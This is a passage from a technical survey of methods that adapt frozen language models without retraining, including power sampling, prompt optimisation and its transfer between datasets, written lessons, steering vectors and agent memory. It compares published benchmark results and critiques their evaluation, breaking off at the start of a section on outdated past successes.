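where ζ(x_t) is the sum of p^α over everything that could follow x_t. The first factor is low-temperature sampling and the second looks ahead. They estimate the second from a few trial continuations, which reduced the time per MATH500 problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. The sampler of Guo and colleagues leaves blocks alone where the model is confident and rewrites from uncertain tokens elsewhere. It was up to 12.6 times as fast as the original. Power-SMC and APPS, two other samplers, keep a population of partial answers and copy the more promising ones.

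The table gives accuracy on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA, in that order, from the results that Guo and colleagues collected.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original power sampler | 74.8 / 57.3 / 38.9 | 70.6 / 62.2 / 31.8 |
| Ji and colleagues | 75.8 / 60.4 / 40.9 | 70.8 / 75.6 / 34.9 |
| Power-SMC | 74.2 / 58.5 / 34.9 | 71.6 / 68.3 / 31.3 |
| APPS | 74.4 / 62.2 / 32.3 | 72.6 / 56.1 / 35.4 |
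| Guo and colleagues, rewriting from anywhere | 75.8 / 60.4 / 42.4 | 71.0 / 61.0 / 35.4 |
| GRPO trained on MATH | 78.5 / 53.7 / 39.9 | 74.0 / 56.1 / 35.4 |

GRPO beats every sampler in mathematics. In programming the samplers match or beat it, and in science the results are mixed. The figures for Guo and colleagues' sampler overstate its performance because they are the best scores from several settings tried on the test questions themselves. Over eight seeds, the setting that scored 42.4% on GPQA averaged 35.7%, and the two that scored 60.4% on HumanEval averaged 55.7% and 57.9%.

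Sampling can also improve a model that has already been trained with reinforcement learning. When Ji and colleagues applied their sampler to the GRPO version of DeepSeek-Math-7B, its scores rose by 1.0 point on MATH500, 2.5 on HumanEval and 3.1 on GPQA.

With Qwen2.5-32B, the original sampler scored 56.7% on HumanEval and the faster one scored 79.3%, although both are meant to sample from the same distribution with the same α. Unless something else in the set-up differed, at least one must be sampling from a distribution far from the intended one.

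### Likelihood as a way to select and vote

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* presents direct evidence that both samplers fail to sample from their target distribution and in practice search for likely text. In one Power-SMC run with 64 partial answers, the effective number fell to about 8 within 64 tokens. At high α, the original sampler accepted rewrites based almost entirely on whether they were more probable.

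If so, simpler searches should work as well. The paper tested a form of best-of-N that needs no trained verifier. This method generates 16 answers in parallel at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. On MATH500 it recovered 80% to 100% of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling for three models. Plain best-of-N, which picks the complete answer with the highest average log-probability per token, recovered about half the gain for two models and all of it for the third.

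The gains did not carry over to science. Power-SMC scored 1.5 to 7.5 points higher than low-temperature sampling on MATH500, but on GPQA the difference ranged from −1.4 to +0.7 points. The method that copied partial answers scored below low-temperature sampling on GPQA for all three models. So for these models, high probability was a useful sign of correctness in mathematics but a poor one in graduate-level science.

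The paper also reports results for models fine-tuned to match the power distribution more closely than any sampler had. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved to 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. Phi-3.5 gained little on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, collapsed into very short answers. The ordinary samplers may avoid this failure because they match the power distribution less closely.

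Sharpening can also make majority voting less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, drew eight solutions per problem from three models and compared an unweighted majority vote with one that weighted each solution by p(x)³. This weighting turns ordinary samples into an estimate of the power distribution at α = 4. It lowered accuracy in seven of nine settings, including all six in mathematics and physics. The worst case was Nemotron-4B on competition mathematics, where the unweighted vote scored 34.1%, a single answer 21.5% and the weighted vote 15.7%.

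The weighted vote usually did worse than counting the eight samples equally because sharpening favors a single likely wording. If several differently worded solutions reach the right answer and one very probable solution reaches a wrong one, an equal vote can choose correctly while sharpening gives the wrong solution most of the weight. In one setting, sharpening raised a typical problem's share of correct solutions from 43% to 46%, but the vote margin fell from 13 points to −7. A solution that is ten times as probable as another gets 1,000 times its weight, so one solution often decides the vote. The weighted vote still beat a single ordinary answer in seven of the nine settings, which fits the earlier findings.

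A fixed α also sharpens the distribution more on some questions than on others. Yang and colleagues show that for α just above 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and sharpened distributions is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of log p(x). If a model's solutions to unfamiliar questions vary more in log probability, an α chosen on familiar questions will sharpen the distribution more than intended. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues weight solutions by their probability rank within each question and limit the advantage of the top ranks. This improved on equal voting in five of the nine settings and never lost more than about 1 point, but its largest gain was only 1.5 points.

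## Prompts, written lessons and steering vectors fitted on one dataset and used on another

A model with frozen weights can still overfit, because developers fit a prompt, a list of lessons or a steering vector to the source data. Power sampling has one main number to choose, α, but a thousand-word prompt has room for rules about individual training questions, and even for their answers. Such additions can raise accuracy on the source data and lower it elsewhere.

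### Optimised prompts on new datasets

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, tested how well prompts transfer between datasets, using 16 datasets and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. They used APE, which has a language model propose instructions that fit labelled examples, then keeps the instruction that scores best. For each pair of datasets, they optimised one prompt on the source data and another on the target data, then compared the two on the target data. The table gives some of the results as percentage accuracy, except for the passage questions, where answers earn partial credit for overlapping words.

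| Source data | Target data | Prompt from source | Prompt from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions with numerical answers | Passage questions with text answers | 20.1 | 63.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 69.2 | 80.1 |
| Flipkart product reviews | Yelp business reviews | 69.1 | 79.7 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | HANS (the same, with misleading word overlap) | 67.2 | 68.4 |
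| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | SocialIQA (social situations) | 79.9 | 75.6 |

The largest loss probably comes more from the form of the answer than from reasoning, since an instruction that suits numerical answers can easily rule out names and phrases. The prompt from RTE lost almost nothing on HANS, even though HANS is a standard test of distribution shift. In the last row, the source prompt beat the one optimised on the target data. OpenbookQA had the most varied wording of the three common-sense datasets, and Li and colleagues suggest that this variety produced a more general prompt. That would fit the experiments in which small models generalised better after training on more varied tasks. However, Li and colleagues' measures of the difference between datasets did not explain the results on every task.

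Prompts optimised on Flipkart also scored less consistently on Yelp, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points over five runs, compared with 0.7 for prompts optimised on Yelp itself.

To make prompts more robust, Li and colleagues generate several prompts from the source data, use them all to label questions from the target data, and keep the labels that most of the prompts agree on. They then optimise a single prompt on both datasets. This improved target accuracy and kept source accuracy at a similar level, but most of the prompts can agree on a wrong label.

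Both prompts in these comparisons are optimised, so the results show what a user loses by not having labelled target data, but not whether a plain prompt would have worked better.

### Broad rules, narrow rules and a plain prompt

Fu and colleagues include a plain prompt in their tests of TextReg, a method designed to keep prompts short and their rules broad. One language model answers training questions, and another, GPT-4o, criticises its errors and rewrites the prompt. TextReg discards criticism that concerns only one example and gives more weight to corrections that recur. If a rewrite lengthens the prompt by more than 20% or narrows its rules, TextReg requests a shorter or more general version.

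Two sets of prompts are fitted on logic puzzles with three objects and tested on versions with five or seven. In one type of puzzle, the model works out the order of the objects from clues, and in the other it tracks them through a series of swaps. A third set is fitted on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, and tested on two similar datasets, SVAMP and MultiArith. TextGrad and REVOLVE are earlier optimisers that also rewrite prompts in response to criticism. The table gives target accuracy in percent, averaged over four small models.

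| Target data | Plain "think step by step" | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 51.5 |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 62.3 | 68.4 |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 64.1 |
| SVAMP | 87.4 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 87.0 |
| MultiArith | 95.6 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

TextGrad and REVOLVE did worse than the plain prompt on four of the six target datasets. TextReg gained about 12 points over the plain prompt on the tracking puzzles, about 2 on the ordering puzzles, and almost nothing on arithmetic.

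The paper's headline figures are larger because they compare TextReg with other optimisers instead of the plain prompt. Its biggest lead over TextGrad, 11.8 points, was with the model Phi-3.5 on five-object ordering, where TextReg scored 57.9% and the plain prompt 57.0%. Its biggest lead over REVOLVE, 16.5 points, was with the same model on seven objects, where TextReg scored 55.2% and the plain prompt 50.5%. Most of each lead came from the other optimiser scoring below the plain prompt.

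Over 12 rewrites, the average length of TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens, while accuracy on seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. On new three-object puzzles, TextGrad's final prompts had the highest accuracy of any method. They raised accuracy over the starting prompt from 91.0% to 92.2% for ordering and from 84.5% to 89.8% for tracking. TextReg's final prompts had 160 tokens and reached 47.0% on the seven-object puzzles. REVOLVE's were shorter, at 131 tokens, but reached only 43.9%, so length alone doesn't explain the difference in accuracy.

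TextReg makes about twice as many calls to GPT-4o as TextGrad. When Fu and colleagues let TextGrad use the extra calls to choose among eight rewrites at each step, TextReg's average lead on the four puzzle datasets shrank by two thirds.

The other control tests the effect of changing models. Qwen2.5-7B answered the training questions, but other models answered the test questions, so the prompts had to transfer to a new model as well as to harder puzzles. On seven-object tracking, Llama-3-8B scored 38.0% with prompts that TextGrad optimised using Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 47.6% with prompts that TextGrad optimised using Llama-3-8B, much closer to TextReg's 50.8% in the same set-up. TextGrad's apparent overfitting to easy puzzles was therefore partly overfitting to Qwen2.5-7B.

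### GEPA and the transfer of its prompts

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, evolves a pool of prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe the main loop:

1. The program picks a prompt from the pool, favouring those that do best on many individual validation questions. These are questions set aside for choosing between prompts.
2. The frozen model uses the prompt to answer a few training questions.
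3. A language model reads the full transcripts, scores and written feedback, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same few questions, it joins the pool and the program scores it on the whole validation set.

GEPA keeps even prompts that are best on only some questions, which prevents the search from getting stuck on one early success. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

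With Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average score on six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO reached 48.9 after 24,000 attempts. GRPO did better on AIME 2025, scoring 38.0% to GEPA's 32.0%. These tests used new questions from the same benchmarks, so they don't show how a prompt performs on a different dataset.

The transfer Agrawal and colleagues report is between models. Prompts optimised with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts optimised with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The Qwen3-8B prompts added 27.7 points on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, but only 3.3 on AIME 2025 and 1.1 on another mathematics benchmark. A HotpotQA prompt can include advice on finding documents that the first search missed, which is useful to any model. There may be less advice of this kind for competition mathematics.

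In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to new subjects. Their agent, built on GPT-5.4, searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right one scores up to 1 depending on its citations. GEPA used 24 training and 24 validation tasks, and the test used 500 tasks on 254 other topics.

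In the first run, the best prompt gained 0.202 on the validation tasks, 2.6 times its gain of 0.079 on the test, where the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. Two more runs gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the test, so the improvement carried over to new topics in all three runs.

Memorisation can't explain the inflated validation score. Almost half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, but this material didn't help. When Lumer and colleagues tested the agent on those same training questions, it gained only 0.090. On new questions about the training topics, it gained 0.071 where the prompt contained memorised answers and 0.154 where it did not.

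A better explanation is that GEPA selected a prompt that had been lucky on 24 tasks. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate the size of this effect. If an optimiser tries k prompts that are no better than the original and keeps the one with the highest score on n validation questions, its apparent gain will be roughly

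(σ / √n) · √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the score difference between two prompts. With σ = 0.24, n = 50 and k = 20, this is 0.034 × 2.45, or about 8 percentage points. The formula is only a rough guide, because successive prompts resemble each other and so do not count as fully independent attempts.

On MATH500, SkillOpt, a related method that edits a document of instructions, raised the validation score by 6 points but the test score by only 0.4. On HotpotQA, it raised a newer Qwen model's validation score from 0.620 to 0.776 but lowered its test score by 3.2 points. GEPA did better in mathematics, with test gains of 5.6 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 7.6 for the Qwen model, but neither method improved HotpotQA test scores for either model. Giummarra and colleagues attribute most of DeepSeek's gain in mathematics to the scoring program being able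 to read more of its answers, whereas the Qwen model solved more problems.

None of these runs involved a change of dataset. If selection has inflated a validation score, accuracy will fall on any new questions, and a researcher who tests only on a new dataset may mistake the fall for an effect of the shift. Separating the two requires testing on fresh questions from the source dataset as well. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA's prompts lose less accuracy between validation and test than those of earlier optimisers, but the loss can still be large with little data. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), which used only 12 to 30 validation questions, GEPA's validation score rose while its test score stayed well below it on several tasks.

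Much of the benefit of the research agent's prompt may have come from a short set of general rules: answer first, attach one citation to each claim, and check that the cited page supports it. Lumer and colleagues tested a version of the prompt with only such rules. On 100 test tasks, it raised the score by 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt. With so few tasks, chance could account for either the 0.047 gain or the remaining 0.036.

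Detailed feedback seems to have helped GEPA find these rules. Test scores rose by 0.075 when it received separate comments on each aspect of the citations, but fell by 0.021 when it received only an overall score. Most of the improvement was in citation quality, and the share of correct answers rose only from 89.5% to 92.5%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether good working habits transfer than about whether reasoning ability does.

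### Lessons from 100 mathematics problems

Like GRPO, Training-Free GRPO compares several attempts at the same question, but it updates a list of written lessons instead of the model's weights. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, ran it on 100 mathematics problems. In each of three passes, the frozen model attempts every problem five times and summarises each attempt. When some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, the model writes a general lesson about what made the difference. It then adds, deletes, merges or rewrites entries in the list, which goes into the prompt for every later problem.

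One lesson is to check that a point in a geometry problem lies within the relevant segment, not on its extension. In one example, the model had to find a length on a segment of 107 units and derived an equation with solutions 294 and 104. Following the lesson, it discarded 294, leaving the correct answer, 104. Without the lessons, it had answered 106.9.

The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus (671 billion parameters) with a tool for running code. The lessons cost about $18 to produce. The table gives the average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

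| Lessons in the prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Written by the model without attempting problems | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| From one attempt per problem | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| From five attempts, without the correct answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| From five attempts, with the correct answers | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Advice the model made up on its own did not help, so the gain came from comparing attempts and knowing which were correct. Like fine-tuning, the lessons therefore added outside information. Qwen3-32B also gained, by 4.4 and 5.9 points, but AIME is so small that these gains amount to only one or two problems.

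Cai and colleagues call AIME "out-of-domain", but the lessons came from mathematics problems too, so the test only shows transfer to a new dataset within one subject. It doesn't measure how the geometry lesson would affect answers to questions about law or biology.

For web search, they produced a separate list of lessons from 100 search tasks. With these lessons, DeepSeek's accuracy on the WebWalkerQA benchmark rose from 63.2% to 67.8%. The accuracy of a smaller model, QwQ-32B, fell from 27.5% to 25.5%, which they take as a sign that the method needs a capable model. But that comparison used only 51 questions, so the drop is from 14 correct answers to 13. When the smaller model had three tries per question, it answered one more question correctly with the lessons than without them.

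They also claim, more broadly, that fine-tuning makes a model good at one domain and worse at others, while a frozen model with lessons does well across domains. They support this with a comparison against two fine-tuned models, ReTool and MiroThinker. The table below adds DeepSeek without lessons, which their comparison leaves out.

| Model | Adapted with | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
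| Qwen2.5-32B | Nothing | 29.6 | 23.1 | 31.9 |
| ReTool (from Qwen2.5-32B) | Fine-tuning on mathematics | 67.0 | 49.3 | 18.3 |
| MiroThinker (from Qwen3-32B) | Fine-tuning on web search | 43.5 | 36.8 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek, 671B | Nothing | 80.0 | 67.9 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek, 671B | Mathematics lessons for AIME, search lessons for web search | 82.7 | 73.3 | 67.8 |

DeepSeek beats both fine-tuned models in every column even without lessons. On web search, it leads ReTool by 49.5 points with lessons and by 44.9 without them, so almost all of the lead comes from using a much larger model. The researchers also load a different list of lessons for each domain, so no lesson from one domain is used in the other.

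The comparison provides evidence that fine-tuning on one task can make a model worse at others. After training on mathematics, ReTool scored 13.6 points lower on web search than the model it came from. The evidence is less clear for MiroThinker, which was trained on web search. It scored below ReTool in mathematics but above Qwen3-32B with thinking mode off (29.1% and 19.5%), so its training may not have harmed its mathematics.

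A fair test would fine-tune a model on mathematics, give the original model mathematics lessons, and try both on web search. The lessons might lower accuracy there, since memories from MATH500 lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy in physics. Using a different list of lessons for each domain avoids this problem only if the system can tell which domain each question belongs to. Li and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason to want one prompt that works across datasets.

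### Steering vectors under changed prompts

ActAdd can derive a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, but most later studies average over many examples. Each example has a question x, an answer y⁺ that shows the desired behaviour and an answer y⁻ that does not. If a(x, y) is the model's activation at a chosen layer when it reads answer y, the steering vector over n examples is

v = (1/n) · Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)].

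During use, the system adds λv to the activations at that layer, where λ sets the strength.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) fitted vectors for 40 datasets on Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They measured how steeply the difference between the model's scores for the desired and undesired answers rises with λ, the vector's multiplier. The results were erratic even on new questions from the source dataset. For several datasets, the vector shifted the model towards the undesired answer on nearly half of the questions.

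The answer format was part of the cause. The questions were multiple choice, and the researchers had placed the desired answer equally often under A and B. Some vectors still worked much better when it was under A, and others when it was under B, so balancing the source data was not enough to keep an irrelevant feature from affecting the vector.

Tan and colleagues created a distribution shift by changing the instructions around the questions, for example telling the model to show more or less of the behaviour. The vectors that worked best under the original instructions usually also worked best under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. On average the vectors became weaker, particularly in Qwen, but a rank correlation doesn't measure this because it compares only their order.

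Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets of instructions, though this correlation was weak. If it holds more widely, vectors may transfer less well in the cases where users most want steering, when a model does not already behave as they wish.

### What predicts whether a vector works

Steering fails for some behaviours because the difference between the two activations varies in direction across the source examples. If it points north for half of the examples and east for the other half, the average points north-east, 45 degrees away from every example. If the two halves point in opposite directions, they cancel out.

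Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this agreement on Llama-2-7B for 36 datasets of the same kind. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In datasets where the individual differences were more similar to their average, the steering vector had a larger effect and shifted the model's answers the wrong way on fewer questions. Overall, it shifted them the wrong way on about a third of questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

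A second predictor is how well the vector's direction separates the two kinds of answer. The researchers measured where each example fell along the line through the average activations for desired and undesired answers. For behaviours that were easy to steer, the examples formed two separate clusters. For the others, the clusters overlapped, so moving an activation along the line did not reliably move it from one behaviour to the other.

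More examples of the same kind would probably not make steering vectors more reliable. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from different random samples were nearly identical (cosine similarities above 0.99), yet many were still unreliable. In prompt optimisation, by contrast, a larger validation set reduces the noise in selecting a prompt. A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), concludes that the method is too simple for many behaviours, because a model may not represent them along any single direction.

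Users can calculate both predictors from source examples before deploying a vector. Vectors that are weak on source data also tend to be weak under changed instructions, so the predictors may help rule out poor candidates. They cannot predict how a particular shift will affect a strong vector, because they use no target data.

These steering experiments all tested behaviour such as expressed personality, flattery and attitudes to risk, along with some questions about truthfulness. None measured accuracy on reasoning problems, and a vector can raise an answer's score without changing which answer the model chooses. Evidence about reasoning would require fitting a vector on one set of problems and measuring its gain in accuracy on another.

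## Rules and memories that a frozen model builds up during use

A system can keep learning during use by saving written rules or records of past attempts while the model's weights stay frozen. It has an advantage over a prompt or list of lessons fitted in advance because it learns from the target questions themselves. But some of the saved entries may be wrong, or right only for the tasks that produced them, and each one can affect many later answers.

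### Scoring each task before learning from it

Researchers can test such a system by scoring its answer to each task and only then letting it learn from that task. Every task is therefore new to the system when it counts. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, apply this protocol to agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with the help of tools. If p_j is the share of an agent's first attempts at task j that succeed, its score over N tasks is

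S = (1/N) · Σ p_j.

The gain is S minus the same model's score when it carries nothing over between tasks. Early tasks count fully toward S even though the memory is still almost empty, so S understates how well the agent does by the end.

Test-time reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually makes several passes over the test questions, rewarding answers that agree with the majority and updating the model's weights. It doesn't use the correct answers, but its final score comes from the same questions it trained on. Zheng and colleagues object that real requests arrive one at a time and need an immediate answer.

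Scoring first doesn't remove every advantage, because all the tasks in a test usually come from one dataset or environment. The protocol measures how well a system adapts to that environment. Checking whether the accumulated memory still helps in a different one requires a separate test.

### Rules written without the correct answers

The system of Zheng and colleagues, TF-TTCL, follows this protocol and receives no feedback at all. For each question:

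1. It retrieves up to 30 stored rules about what to do and 30 about what to avoid, choosing those closest in meaning to the question.
2. The model answers the original question, rewrites it in four ways, and answers each version.
3. The system groups the five answers by their final result and treats the largest group as correct. If all five differ, it learns nothing from the question.
4. It picks the most confident answer from the largest group and the most confident one from the other groups, judging confidence by perplexity. The second is meant to be an error that the model is likely to repeat.
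5. The model compares the two answers and writes one rule to follow and one to avoid, which the system stores.

In the pizza problem, Henry shares seven pizzas of eight slices each with three friends. The correct answer is 56 / 4 = 14 slices, while dividing by three leaves Henry out and gives 18⅔. If most of the answers are 14, the system stores the lesson to include Henry.

If three of the five answers divide by three, TF-TTCL follows the same steps and stores the opposite advice. If each answer makes this mistake independently with probability 0.6, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. TF-TTCL gives the model the rules it retrieves for all five answers to a later question, so a bad rule about sharing can push the next majority towards the same mistake. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often a wrong majority led to a stored rule.

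The table gives their accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Tent and TLM are forms of test-time training. Training-Free GRPO normally learns from known answers, but here it had to use majority votes.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Minerva (science and mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.5 | 49.2 | 3.3 | 21.0 |
| Tent | 70.2 | 49.2 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
| TLM | 85.1 | 50.0 | 6.7 | 19.5 |
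| Training-Free GRPO | 86.5 | 53.0 | 3.3 | 21.7 |
| TF-TTCL | 87.5 | 54.0 | 13.3 | 24.6 |

TF-TTCL had the highest score on every dataset, although on AIME the model solved four of 30 problems, up from one. Tent, which trains the model to be more confident, lowered its GSM8K score by 12 points. TF-TTCL also improved larger models. Qwen3-235B rose from 89.2% to 95.5% on GSM8K, and Qwen-Plus solved 23 AIME problems, up from 9, compared with 21 using Training-Free GRPO.

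It is less clear how much of this comes from the stored rules. The next table shows what happened when Zheng and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system. The Finance score measures word overlap with reference answers to financial questions, from 0 to 1.

| Version | GSM8K | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.49 | 0.225 |
| Full system | 87.49 | 0.286 |
| – without rewording the question | 87.11 | 0.285 |
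| – without contrasting answers | 85.97 | 0.264 |
| – with randomly chosen rules | 87.41 | 0.267 |
| – without rules to follow | 87.19 | 0.281 |
| – without rules to avoid | 86.88 | 0.267 |

On GSM8K, about 70% of the gain remained without the contrast step, and choosing rules at random lowered the score by only one question out of 1,319. Zheng and colleagues conclude that rules for mathematics are general enough to help no matter which ones the system retrieves. Alternatively, much of the gain may come from sampling more answers. The system took twice as long as a single call to return an answer, even with its calls running in parallel, so that answer probably draws on the extra samples.

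Relevant rules mattered more on Finance, but many of them concerned style, such as giving the main point first and leaving out legal caveats. The researchers also instructed the model to answer like a top contributor to a financial forum. Greater word overlap therefore shows that the system adapted to the expected style, but it is weak evidence that its financial advice improved.

Agreement between answers was a better signal than the model's own judgement. When a language model judged which answers were good, GSM8K accuracy was 82.6%, almost the same as without adaptation. But on AIME, where Llama solved one problem in 30 unaided, most of its majority answers must have been wrong.

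### Past attempts in the context or in the weights

Mirtaheri and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran a larger comparison in November 2026 with feedback from outside the model. They used Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments:

- SWE-bench: 22 reported faults to fix in xarray, a Python library.
- AppWorld: 21 tasks that involve managing files through simulated apps.
- ScienceWorld: 22 tasks of measuring temperatures and melting points in a text-based laboratory.
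- BIRD-Critic: 44 faulty queries to repair for one financial database.

The agent first makes 16 attempts at each task, which count towards its score. It then learns from them and makes at least 16 more attempts at the same task, which provide experience but don't count. An automatic grader reports the result of each attempt.

The agent can keep past attempts in its context word for word. It saves either the best attempt from every round, even if it failed, or only successes, with at most one per task. When the 75,776-token allowance is full, it either drops the oldest attempts or stops adding new ones. These choices give four context policies. The agent can also update its weights with GRPO or SDPO. SDPO is a form of self-distillation that trains the model to match the predictions it would make if it could also see a successful attempt or the feedback. Counting combinations of context policies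 and weight updates, there are 14 mechanisms. The table gives the mean success rate, in percent, over the four environments and five task orders.

| Attempts kept in context | Frozen weights | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 27.1 | 37.0 |
| Best of each round, drop oldest | 46.3 | 44.9 | 47.4 |
| Best of each round, stop adding | 43.5 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| Successes only, drop oldest | 47.9 | 49.0 | 50.3 |
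| Successes only, stop adding | 49.4 | 48.2 | 51.6 |

Every context policy gained more than either weight update did alone. GRPO improved all four policies on average, but the 2.2 points it added to the best result are small compared with the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. The strongest evidence for combining context policies with weight updates comes from the policy that saved the best of each round and stopped adding. GRPO added 6.3 points to that policy and helped in all 20 pairings of environment and task order, compared with 13 or 14 of the 20 for the other policies. SDPO raised the mean under two policies and lowered it under the other two.

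The averages conceal large differences between environments. The next table uses the policy with the best mean, which saves only successes and stops adding.

| Environment | No adaptation | GRPO | Context | Context and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| AppWorld | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| BIRD-Critic | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |

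The best choice of which attempts to save also depended on the benchmark. When the agent dropped its oldest attempts, saving failures as well as successes, instead of only successes, raised its score on SWE-bench from 35.1% to 39.4% but lowered it on AppWorld from 77.9% to 66.9%. A likely reason is that the agent seldom succeeded on SWE-bench, so saving only successes discarded most of its experience there.

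Task order also affected the results. One policy that saved only successes scored between 24.4% and 57.1% on ScienceWorld across the five runs, while the unadapted model scored between 13.4% and 17.6%. A single run could therefore have made the policy look modest or excellent.

The conditions favoured memory. The AppWorld tasks are three variants of each of seven templates, and the ScienceWorld tasks come in only two types, so the model had often attempted a very similar task before. Few users would make 32 attempts at each job and have them all graded. The study is good evidence that a frozen model can adapt to an unfamiliar environment if it keeps working there and receives reliable feedback.

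### Skipped checks

The agent used past attempts to avoid repeating work. It searched code, looked up documentation and surveyed its surroundings less often, and even its successful attempts took fewer steps. But it also skipped work that new tasks still required. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repair without first running a query. Wrong submissions and successes both became more common on these tasks and on SWE-bench, because the agent left fewer attempts unfinished.

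In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill between the payer and three roommates. In one attempt, an agent with memory alone read the bill correctly but requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted without checking. An agent that combined memory with GRPO requested the correct $29.75 and read back its three requests before submitting. Over 16 attempts, the memory-only agent succeeded ten times and the agent with GRPO succeeded every time. The agent with GRPO checked its work after its last change in 44% of attempts, compared with 6% for the memory-only agent.

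Mirtaheri and colleagues found a similar pattern in all four environments. With GRPO, the agent still needed fewer lookups, but it more often retested its code after editing it, inspected its experiments, and queried the database before submitting. GRPO rewards the outcome of attempts made with the memory in context, so it can discourage shortcuts that the memory encourages but fail on the current task.

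The researchers caution that they measured how often the agent checked but did not show that checking caused the higher success. In the last database task of one run, the agent with memory and GRPO ran a query in every attempt and succeeded in 2 of 16. The agent with memory and SDPO never ran one and succeeded in 6.

### Memories moved to another environment

To test transfer, Mirtaheri and colleagues took agents that had learned through both context and GRPO in one environment, stopped all further learning, and moved them to the other three. They also tested each agent's memory with the original model and its new weights without the memory.

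Memories from all three other environments raised success on SWE-bench and lowered it on AppWorld. The complete agents showed the same pattern, while the new weights alone had mixed effects. These results come from one of the five task orders and from one agent for each of two context policies, so they don't show how much the effect varies between runs. The memories came from an agent whose weights were changing, and a frozen agent might have collected different ones.

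The experiment doesn't show why the direction of the effect differed. One possible reason is that the unadapted model often ran out of steps on SWE-bench, so examples of finishing any task might have helped. On AppWorld it already succeeded more than half the time, so unsuitable examples could have turned more successes into failures.

Deleting the memory did not restore the GRPO agents' original behaviour. On AppWorld, the agents with their new weights but no memory did worse than the original model, even on tasks they had practised.

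Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LifeMem*, filled one memory with past attempts from ten environments in turn, including household tasks, web searches and data analysis, and tested three language models on separate tasks. With three existing memory methods, later additions reduced accuracy on earlier tasks in eight of nine combinations of method and model. The average relative loss was as high as 9%.

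Memory still raised average accuracy in all but one of those combinations, but some individual scores fell sharply. On web browsing, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 48.1% without memory and between 32.8% and 34.3% with each of the four memory methods tested, including the researchers' own, LifeMem.

LifeMem groups attempts by the procedure they follow and writes a general skill for each group, so one skill may summarise attempts from several environments. It limits interference by retrieving complete attempts only from the new task's environment, along with the skills attached to them. Later additions to the memory improved accuracy on earlier tasks by 3% to 7% on average.

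The difference also appeared on tasks that the memory had not covered. Qiu and colleagues tested the system on fact checking after it had learned question answering with the same encyclopedia, and on airline customer service after it had learned retail customer service. LifeMem scored 6 to 9 points above the no-memory baseline, while the three older methods scored below that baseline in half of their comparisons. But LifeMem still depended on similar tasks arriving together. Shuffling the order of the tasks it learned from lowered its average accuracy by 4.5 points with GPT-4o-mini and 3.7 with DeepSeek.

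### Past successes in an outdated format

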